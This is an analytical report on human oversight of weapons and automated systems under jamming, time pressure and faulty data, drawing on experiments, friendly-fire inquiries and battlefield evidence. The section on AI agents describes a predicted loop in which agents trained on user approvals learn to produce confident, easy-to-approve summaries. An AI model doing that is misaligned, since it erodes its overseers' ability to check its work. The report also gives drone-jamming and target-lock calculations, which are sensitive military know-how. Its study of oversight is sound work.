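A slow link widens the difference between letting an operator veto an attack and requiring the operator's approval. Suppose four drones signal simultaneously that they will fire in 30 seconds, their pictures take five seconds to arrive, a command takes another five, and each check takes ten. The operator can check two drones in time to veto them, and the other two fire unchecked. If the drones needed approval instead, all four would be checked, but the last approval would arrive 50 seconds after the signal, 20 seconds later than the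 planned firing time. That delay might be acceptable in an attack on a parked truck, but not in defence against an incoming missile.

### Long watches and sudden takeovers

Operators miss things when they are idle as well as when they are short of time. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. In 2013 Cummings and other colleagues ran a four-hour simulation in which drones needed human input only every 10 to 30 minutes. The participants were distracted almost half the time. Four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time, so people can apparently let their attention wander and still do well if they check back often enough. This only works if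 they have a picture of the situation to check.

In an experiment published in 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants choose routes for a car journey with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide by themselves than those who had worked manually. They had noticed the facts on the screen as well as the other participants had, but they understood less well what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from making decisions to watching the system make them.

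An operator whose link returns after an outage is worse off than one who could watch a screen throughout. If the drone will strike in 20 seconds, the operator needs to learn where it is, what it is aiming at and what has changed, and still send an abort command in time. Endsley and Kiris's experiment suggests that the operator might recover the facts quickly but take longer to understand them, though it did not include a break in communications.

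A display can help operators turn their attention back to a machine they have not been watching. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise US Air Force experiments on switching between the cameras of two distant drones. In one version the picture changed instantly, while in others the display pulled back to a computer-generated view from about 12,000 feet and then moved down to the second drone over several seconds. People made better decisions about where to point the second camera after the slower change, and the results favoured letting them steer during the high view. A control station could draw such a view from stored maps while the link was down. The view would show roads and villages correctly but not recent arrivals such as a bus, so the operator would need to see clearly which parts were old.

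Ruff and Calhoun also report mode errors, in which people act on a mistaken belief about what the automation is set to do. Participants assigned tasks to drones and then planned the drones' routes, and they did better when both steps had similar levels of automation. Uneven jamming could produce the same confusion across a group. If three of eight drones lost contact and switched to preset rules while the other five still waited for approval, the operator would have to remember which drones were in which mode. This extension is plausible, but the experiments did not test it because they varied automation between tasks, not between drones.

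In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan had people operate a remote manipulator arm with delays of up to about three seconds. People moved the arm a little, waited to see the result and moved it again, so the task took longer as the delay and the number of moves increased. They could work this way because the arm stayed still while they waited. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres in two seconds, so an operator who steers a drone by a picture two seconds old is aiming at a place the truck has left. Software on the drone can follow the truck without this delay, which is a strong practical reason to automate the last part of the flight. The operator still decides whether to continue or stop, but that command also arrives late.

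### Fifty kilobits a second

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed its CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) for links that still work but carry very little data. The programme produced software that lets a group of drones work together where jamming makes remote piloting impossible. According to Paul Scharre, whom Atherton quotes in *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*, developers under the specifications were to count on no more than 50 kilobits a second back to the human commander. Scharre compares this to a 1990s modem and thinks it could carry a snapshot of a military object perhaps every other second.

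That works out at 12.5 kilobytes per snapshot, enough for a compressed picture of about 320 by 240 pixels. If the picture covers ground 100 metres wide, a seven-metre truck is about 22 pixels long and a person is less than two pixels wide. A commander could probably see a large vehicle on a road, but not whether it was a military truck or a farm lorry, or whether anyone was climbing out with raised hands.

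Narrowing the picture to 20 metres makes the truck 112 pixels long and a person about eight pixels wide. The commander could then check the label much better, but would no longer see the bus 30 metres up the road. If the drone's software chooses which 20 metres to send, and sends only the area around the object it has labelled as a target, the commander's evidence is no longer independent of the software's advice. The commander could ask for a second, wider picture, but that would take another two seconds.

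The whole group also has to share this rate. If six drones took turns, each would send a picture every 12 seconds, and a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would move about 167 metres between pictures from the same drone. Fifty kilobits a second therefore suits decisions about things that change slowly, such as whether to attack a radar station on a hilltop, but is much less suitable for judging whether an attack on a moving vehicle is still lawful. Still images could also miss a change that would be obvious on video, such as soldiers dropping their weapons.

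DARPA reported that in tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, drones running the software kept to their mission plan without live human direction after communications failed. This result does not show how well a commander judged the drones' targets from the pictures that got through.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would accept a more distant role for people. They list limited bandwidth, delay and unstable signals among the reasons some civilian research on robots does not apply directly to war. They think the idea of human control implies that people manage machines in detail, and that armed forces should instead command machines as officers command subordinates, by stating a purpose and limits and leaving the method open. Such an order needs no bandwidth once given. But an officer can leave the method to a lieutenant because they share training and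 the lieutenant can recognise when the order no longer serves its purpose. Hepworth and colleagues judge that several principles of this style of command apply to machines only in some contexts.

### Workload in DARPA's swarm trials

A later DARPA programme, OFFSET, tested how many robots one person could command in the field. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, by Julie Adams and colleagues, reports on the commander's workload. In the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in 2021, a commander used a virtual-reality display to direct a swarm of more than 100 flying and ground robots around an urban training site. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from wearable sensor data. The estimate often came close to the overload threshold but exceeded it only about 3 per cent of the time.

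This is far above the dozen or so machines in most simulator studies, and the equation shows how it is possible. The commander gave orders to groups, for example to survey a building, and the robots divided up the work. If an order takes 15 seconds and covers 20 robots, the commander spends less than a second per robot. That is enough to direct a search, but nobody could examine 20 separate targets in 15 seconds, so a commander who had to approve each attack would have a much lower fan-out.

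The exercise, which used mock targets and no live weapons, is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm without being overwhelmed. But its workload estimate does not measure how many wrong attacks that person would stop. A commander who had stopped checking the robots' reports might also have a low estimated workload.

### Signs that oversight is declining

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, while a drone operator may do the job for months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising automated systems wears down the abilities it requires. They are writing about AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little direction. A user of such an agent has to approve a stream of requests while trying to get work done, and may stop paying attention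 to what the requests contain.

They propose several ways to detect this. An organisation could time each review and look for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or that take no longer when the work gets more complicated. It could track how often people overrule the system, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes are higher. It could also plant errors deliberately and check whether reviewers catch them.

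Only the seeded-error tests directly measure whether people catch errors. Reviews may get shorter because people are getting careless or because they are getting better at the job. Overrules may become rarer because people have given up objecting or because the software has improved. The rate can also stay steady while the overrules themselves are poor, as with the erratic reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the recordings to rate staff, which would encourage people to produce good numbers. An analyst who knew that reviews under ten seconds looked bad could wait ten seconds and approve without looking.

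Researchers have measured some declines of this sort, mostly outside the armed forces. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that doctors became less likely to accept computer alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated ones. They found no general decline over time in how doctors responded to a newly introduced alert. This suggests that useless repetition did more harm than long use alone, and designers could reduce that repetition.

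There is also evidence that people can lose skill when they rely on automation. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in about 22 per cent of patients, compared with 28 per cent before its introduction. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. An intelligence analyst could likewise get worse at spotting vehicles after relying on software to mark them, and would then struggle if jamming cut the software off.

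People who learn a task with AI may never gain the skill. In a randomised experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored about 50 per cent in a test afterwards, while the others scored 67 per cent. An army that trained its analysts only on software-marked images would run a similar risk.

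### Supervising AI agents

The evidence on agents themselves is thinner, and not all of it points to decline. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, or from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Anthropic was studying its own product, and the figures do not show how many of the agent's mistakes went unnoticed under either arrangement.

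Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and others in which experienced developers took shortcuts when supervising coding agents. The developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are evidence of how people review, but not that the quality of their review declines over months. A drone operator might similarly check that a planned route stays inside the permitted area and assume that the target is right.

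Other claims in the paper are predictions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that if developers train an agent on users' approvals, tired users will teach it to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, and users will then check even less. They describe this feedback loop as possible but do not measure it. The same thing could happen in a targeting system if engineers treated operators' approvals as proof that its labels were correct. Engineers could avoid this by retraining the software only on cases that someone had confirmed by other means.

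Research on agents applies best to similar work, such as reviewing long lists of recommendations that are mostly right. An analyst approving targets at headquarters has much in common with a developer approving an agent's commands, but the operator of a drone in flight has less. A developer can usually pause the agent, read the code for an hour and restore an earlier version, whereas a strike is irreversible, may have to be decided in 30 seconds, and may rest on information that an enemy is falsifying. Soldiers also have training, rules of engagement and a chain of command, which could make them more careful than developers or more reluctant to reject a recommendation.

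One finding about organisations does transfer well. Gaube and colleagues distinguish live supervision of single decisions from longer-term oversight, in which people study the system's results over days or weeks and then change the software, the task or the staffing. Longer-term oversight needs no working link at the moment of attack. After a week of jamming, a unit could examine the recordings from every drone that had lost contact and shorten the permitted flight time for the next week. The change would come too late for anyone a drone had wrongly killed, and the review works only if the recordings survive, which is unlikely for a weapon that explodes on its target.

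No published experiment appears to combine jamming, time pressure and faulty advice in a weapons task. The 12-person simulation put people under time pressure and let them make fatal mistakes, but its link never failed. The aircraft-identification experiments gave people wrong advice and short deadlines, but the screen stayed stable. OFFSET used real radios and robots but did not measure how many planted errors the commander caught.

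Adding up the separate results could be misleading, because the three problems can make one another worse. Suppose an analyst with clear video and two minutes catches 70 per cent of wrong labels. A shorter deadline might reduce that to 50 per cent if the analyst can still glance at the video, and a blurred picture might do the same if there is time to ask for another. If the deadline is short and the picture is blurred, the analyst cannot see the hay bales on the farm lorry or wait for a better image, and must rely mostly on the software's label.

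## Accidents and false alarms in which people relied on automated warnings

Outside the laboratory, crews have faced poor communications, short deadlines and faulty data at the same time. Investigators often have recordings, so they can compare the data on the screens with what people believed at the time. In four well-known cases, a crew shot down an airliner or a friendly jet. In three others, officers received a false warning of nuclear attack and rejected it.

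### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when its radar detected an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used. The aircraft was an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Seven minutes after the airliner took off, the cruiser fired two missiles at it on the orders of Captain Will Rogers, killing all 290 people on the plane.

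The ship's Aegis system, a network of radar, computers and displays that also controls the missiles, had tracked the flight correctly. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the recordings show the airliner climbing steadily on a nearly constant course. Its transponder was sending a Mode III code, which civil aircraft use. But people in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, reported a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and said the aircraft was descending.

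The first official account repeated their mistakes. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The Navy's inquiry found that it was climbing through 10,000 feet at between 400 and 475 miles an hour, inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The error in speed was fairly small, but the false report of a dive was much more serious because it made an airliner look like an attacker.

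The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. Once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, people fitted later readings to that belief. An operator may also have left his transponder query aimed at the airfield, where a military aircraft could have answered it. The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Later writers have added that the data network gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who typed in the old number would have read the wrong altitude.

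The crew believed one another's reports over correct data on their own consoles, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

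One officer on the Vincennes suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight. A sailor searched the airline timetable but missed the entry for flight 655, which had left about 27 minutes late. According to the Iran Chamber Society, the crew of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before the Vincennes fired.

Rogers had weak grounds for treating the airliner's silence after radio warnings as hostile. An investigation for the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, found that seven of the challenges went out on a military distress frequency that the airliner could not receive, UPI (1988) reported. The Aviationist's *Airspace violations* (2012) counts four more attempts on the civil emergency channel. Pilots who hear a warning to an unidentified aircraft may not realise that it is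 for them, and only one warning identified the flight by its own code. It came from the Sides about 40 seconds before the missiles struck, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says*.

He also had little time to weigh this. The airliner was about nine miles away, a distance an attacker flying at 450 miles an hour would have covered in about 72 seconds. Carlucci and Crowe decided that the mistakes did not amount to negligence, and nobody was disciplined. The approval papers attached to Fogarty (1988), *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, include an instruction to withdraw one administrative censure.

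### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, the faulty information came from the weapon system itself, the American Patriot, which uses radar, computers and launchers to defend against aircraft and missiles. An operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and investigated the Patriot accidents for the Army. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces them to choices the Army made long before the war.

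Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and a false shot would have mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot operates lower, where friendly jets share the sky with enemy missiles. Hawley calls its algorithms brittle because they handle ambiguous cases badly. Crews were at first instructed not to use the automatic mode. That changed after Patriots fired automatically at Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army then shortened training, assigned less experienced crews to the system and encouraged them to trust it.

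On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The Tornado had not answered the battery's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that prompts an aircraft's transponder to send a code, probably because the jet's IFF equipment had failed.

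The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had to contact headquarters through a neighbouring unit and could not see the full picture of the airspace. According to the board, their training had concentrated on general threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. A person made the decision to fire, but had little information beyond the machine's label.

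After that accident, commanders tried to ensure that they could review a target again before firing. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a nonexistent ballistic missile, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that the batteries prepare. Because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, searching for a missile, found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

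The director's order reached the launchers, so a better link would not have helped. He either did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in, which makes this a mode error like those in the laboratory studies of drone operators. The safeguard had left the last step before firing to a person who did not know it was the last step.

An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the engagement after launch, when the board thought there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight. He thinks that the crews in both accidents did what the Army had trained them to do, and that the launch crew probably never knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

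The Air Force then took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives before a higher headquarters can approve a shot. The batteries fired no more missiles in that campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the restriction was never tested against one.

Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. He therefore has an interest in showing that he was right, but his explanation is not just hindsight. He accepts that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error people will make much better than they can predict how many will occur or when. By his count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. That share is alarming, but 11 engagements are too few to give a reliable rate.

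Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate for supervising an automated system. The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But crews still made similar mistakes when the Army tested software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley wants longer training built around difficult cases, and he wants crews to develop trust in the system gradually, from experience. He would still use a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, because people who insisted on checking each target could not keep up.

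### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 jets as they came in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The crew of the Gettysburg, which was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group, had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen.

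Two systems should have enabled the crew of USS Gettysburg to recognize the F/A-18 Super Hornet they shot down as friendly. Link 16, a military data network, shares the positions of friendly aircraft, and IFF queries each aircraft directly. Both had been failing for weeks, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation. On the evening of the shootdown, Link 16 was down from about six o'clock until just after nine. It had been back for more than two hours when the ship fired, but it still performed poorly. Investigators found that the people on watch did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

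The ship had also been receiving less data from its other sensors. Its crew had reduced radar coverage so that a helicopter could land and had restored it shortly before the engagements, while the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets therefore appeared as "unknown" on a night when the Houthis had fired drones and cruise missiles at the group.

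A hypothetical example shows how much it could matter that the crew did not know about the IFF fault. Suppose that 20 friendly jets return on a night when one enemy missile arrives. If IFF failed to get an answer from one jet in 100, as it normally might, there would be 0.2 silent jets for every missile, and a silent contact would be a missile about five times in six. If it failed to get an answer from half the jets, there would be ten silent jets, and a silent contact would be a missile only one time in 11. The screen could look the same in both cases, so an operator who believed that IFF was working would reasonably fear the contact, unaware that the fault was a good reason to wait.

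The investigation nevertheless found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. They failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for stepping in to stop a superior's or colleague's mistake, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain his understanding of it.

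The second shot is harder to excuse. At 11.25 p.m. GMT, a military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what the display had earlier marked as a missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The ship fired both shots between 11.25 and 11.26, so anyone who understood the call had perhaps a minute to save the second jet. The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. People on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to stop. The investigators concluded that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot.

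This was more likely because the crews did not know each other well. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's strikes. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, weak backup and poor cohesion as the causes. It omits the faulty equipment, which the investigation itself included among the circumstances. According to The War Zone, one Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and another said that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

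### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Investigators have published much less about the most recent cases. In March 2026 three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command initially said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake, Ryan reported in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a preliminary inquiry then pointed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

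In September the Congressional Research Service counted the three jets as losses to friendly fire, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026), but neither government appears to have published a final finding on the cause. On 4 December the United States lost an F-16 near Iran, and early indications were that another American fighter had hit it, according to *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026). If these early accounts are right, a pilot fired in each case, rather than a ground battery. Neither case can count as evidence for or against automation until investigators establish what the pilots' displays showed and which links were working.

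### Training data and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a large Soviet missile strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard.

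Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly. None had detected a launch, and after about six minutes the officers concluded that there was no attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. The warning was convincing because the scenario was designed to look like a real attack, but there were no missiles for the radars to detect.

The next failure, on 3 June 1980, produced a less convincing warning. Displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 220. The number kept changing, and screens at different command centres did not match. Bomber crews started their engines while officers called NORAD, whose sensors had detected nothing. The same failure occurred three days later. Engineers traced it to a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check its lines, with zeros where the number of missiles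 would go, and the failing chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

Officers in both years could telephone the sensor sites to check the warning. The faults lay between the sensors and the screens, so the sensors still gave independent evidence. The rules also separated warning from launch, so an officer who doubted the screen could ask for confirmation before anyone had to decide whether to fire or risk being killed.

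People responded to the alarms with steps that would have made a real launch easier, such as starting engines and sending up the command aircraft. Soviet observers could have detected some of this activity and read it as preparation for an attack. Staff at the command centres stopped the error from leading to a launch, but forces had already begun preparing.

### Petrov's alarm and the dispute about it

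Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Relations between the two countries were especially tense because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre near Moscow that received the satellite data. He told his superiors that the alarm was false.

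Petrov could not check the warning as the Americans had checked theirs, because this time the sensors themselves were wrong. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flame of rocket engines. Operators who studied the satellite's visual image could not make out a missile, but the poor light made that weak evidence. Ground radars could not confirm or rule out an attack for many more minutes.

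Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he believed a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He was also an engineer who knew the warning system well, including how it might fail, and thought the Soviet Union had put it into service too early. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, had learned to trust their system. Petrov still later described his confidence as about 50-50.

Russia's mission to the United Nations and Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, have both questioned the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. When a campaign group honoured Petrov in New York in 2006, the mission replied that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, and that a launch would have required confirmation from several independent systems. The Russian government had an obvious interest in making its procedures look safe, but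 Podvig has also argued that the satellite alarm alone was very unlikely to lead to a launch. He thinks Soviet commanders would have waited for other evidence.

It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov's report. Some accounts say the system passed the alarm to higher headquarters automatically, in which case he was advising people who already knew about it. Much of the detail comes from interviews he gave in the 1990s and later, when he was recalling a few frightening minutes from years before. General Yury Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, confirmed that the false alarm happened and that Petrov was on duty.

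If Podvig is right, a wrong report from Petrov would have had less serious consequences, but Petrov's judgement was still sound. A confirmed warning from the duty officer would have put pressure on leaders who already feared a surprise attack, and nobody can know how they would have responded. Petrov correctly rejected a false alarm at one of several stages where someone could have stopped it.

### Comparing the seven cases

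The table scores each case against the four conditions for human control. "Yes" means a condition was present, even if people failed to use it. The scores for time and information are judgements, because inquiries disagree about what a crew could reasonably have noticed.

| Case | Independent information | Time | Working channel | Authority to refuse | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Misread correct data and fired |
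| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | No | No | Partly | Partly | Acted on a wrong label |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Released an automatic shot without meaning to |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Misidentified the jets and fired |
| Training data, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rejected the warning |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rejected the warning |
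| Petrov, 1983 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Rejected the warning |

Several scores need explaining. On the Vincennes, the link to the missiles worked, but most of the warnings to the airliner did not get through. On paper, the Patriot crews were free to refuse, but the Army had taught them to trust the system. Petrov was free to call the alarm false, but his duties put pressure on him to pass it on. The Gettysburg's "yes" for time follows the Navy's finding for the whole group, though "partly" would be fairer for the second jet alone.

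Having a person involved did not prevent disaster in the first four cases. Aboard the Vincennes, people introduced the fatal error. In the Tornado case a person approved the machine's mistake, and in the F/A-18 case a person unknowingly completed one. The Gettysburg's crew lacked information because of the ship's equipment, and then drew the wrong conclusion. Removing the person would not clearly have helped either. In automatic mode, both Patriot batteries would have fired at their false targets. The Vincennes case is the best argument for trusting the machine, but the ship's radar data could not show what a pilot intended, and a fully automatic ship would still have needed a rule for aircraft that did not answer.

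All four conditions were fully present only in 1979 and 1980, and people caught the error both times. The Gettysburg met the conditions more fully than Petrov's command centre did, but its crew still fired. The conditions make it possible for someone to catch a mistake, but they do not ensure that anyone will look at the evidence or speak up to a captain who has already decided.

The nuclear officers also had the advantage that a false alarm was the more likely explanation, because nobody had fired at them and no warning of a nuclear attack had proved true in more than 30 years. The air-defence crews had real enemies nearby and could die if they waited. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark did not defend it against an Iraqi jet, and two missiles killed 37 of them. The captain of the Vincennes knew about that accident when he decided to fire a year later. A list of mistaken firings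 leaves out deaths like those on the Stark, which happened because nobody fired in time.

The table cannot show how often human control works, because governments investigate shootdowns at length, while an operator who rejects a false track usually leaves only a line in a log. Hawley, for example, mentions reports of near misses with Patriot in 1991. Nuclear cases have the opposite bias. Every known case ended without a nuclear war, because if officers had failed to reject one of the major false alarms, there might be nobody left to study it.

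Measuring how often people judge warnings correctly requires a count of all the warnings they faced, including the routine ones. In October 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that American officers had held 147 conferences in the 18 months to June 1980 to assess whether a warning might mean an attack. The officers rejected every warning. Most were much less convincing than the 1979 false alarm caused by training data, so the record is weak evidence of how people would handle a rare false alarm that looks real.

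## Evidence from Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Armies in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran have made far more decisions with the help of software than the crews in the accident records did. They have published little about how people reviewed those decisions, so most of the evidence comes from officials, manufacturers, anonymous officers and outside analysts. The main strain on human control came from jamming in Ukraine, from the short time officers reportedly spent on each case in Gaza, and from the number of targets in Iran.

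### Why the link fails near the target

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching the picture from the drone's camera. A jammer sends out noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so the noise drowns the pilot's commands as the drone gets closer to the jammer:

*r* = *k* × (*p* / *j*)²

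Here *r* is the strength of the noise relative to the pilot's signal, *k* is the jammer's power relative to that of the pilot's transmitter, and *p* and *j* are the drone's distances from the pilot and the jammer.

Suppose the two transmitters are equally powerful and the jammer sits beside a truck ten kilometres from the pilot. When the drone is halfway to the truck, the jammer's noise and the pilot's signal are equally strong. One kilometre from the truck, the noise is 81 times stronger. If the drone's radio can cope with noise up to 100 times stronger than the signal, the link fails about 910 metres from the truck. At 100 kilometres an hour, that is 33 seconds before impact.

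The link can also fail without a jammer. A drone diving on a truck drops behind trees and hills, which block the radio signal. In both cases the pilot loses control in the last part of the flight, just as the picture becomes clear enough to show who is near the truck.

### Guidance after a pilot has locked the target

Onboard terminal guidance takes over for that last stretch. The pilot flies until the truck is visible, places a box around it on the screen and confirms the choice. A small computer on the drone then stores the image inside the box, finds the closest match in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre, all without a radio link.

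The tracking software doesn't have to recognise the object it follows, and it would track an ambulance just as well as a truck if the pilot had put the box on one. Software that chooses targets also has to classify the objects in view and pick one to attack. American policy would normally class a drone that only tracks the pilot's choice as semi-autonomous.

According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, full autonomy remains rare in Ukraine, and most autonomy there is used for terminal guidance, navigation through jamming or collision avoidance. One possible exception is the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 could search for and select targets by itself. The agency was describing an enemy's weapon, and its statement did not show how well the drone selected targets.

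With terminal guidance, the pilot must choose between locking on early, before the jammer takes effect, and waiting for a better picture. Suppose the camera has 1,280 pixels across a 30-degree view. A seven-metre truck is about 33 pixels long from 500 metres away but only 17 from a kilometre away. Locking on at a kilometre also leaves 36 seconds of flight in which a bus could arrive, compared with 18 at 500 metres. A stronger jammer therefore makes the pilot decide earlier, with a worse picture and more time for the scene to change before impact. The tracking box may also slip to another vehicle if two trucks pass each other or smoke hides the target.

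### Hit rates and who supplied them

The published hit rates come from people in different positions. Max Makarchuk, who led work on AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology body, gave Reuters estimates in October 2024. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, published theirs in February 2025. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington published hers in March. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak who had served in a drone unit in Ukraine, described his team's records in War on the Rocks in June.

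| Source | Kind of source | Without onboard guidance | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makarchuk, October 2024 | Named official | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a forecast |
| Watling and Reynolds, February 2025 | Outside analysis | 20–40% reach the target | No separate figure |
| Bondar, March 2025 | Outside analysis | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Jajcay, June 2025 | Named witness | 43% of flights | No separate figure |

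The rates do not all measure the same thing. Jajcay's rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions his team had declined because of weather, faults or interference. Watling and Reynolds counted drones that reached a target, and noted that most hits did not destroy it. Bondar's comparison is the most favourable to onboard guidance, but it was not a controlled trial, and better crews may have received the better drones. None of the four rates measures how often a drone hit the wrong object.

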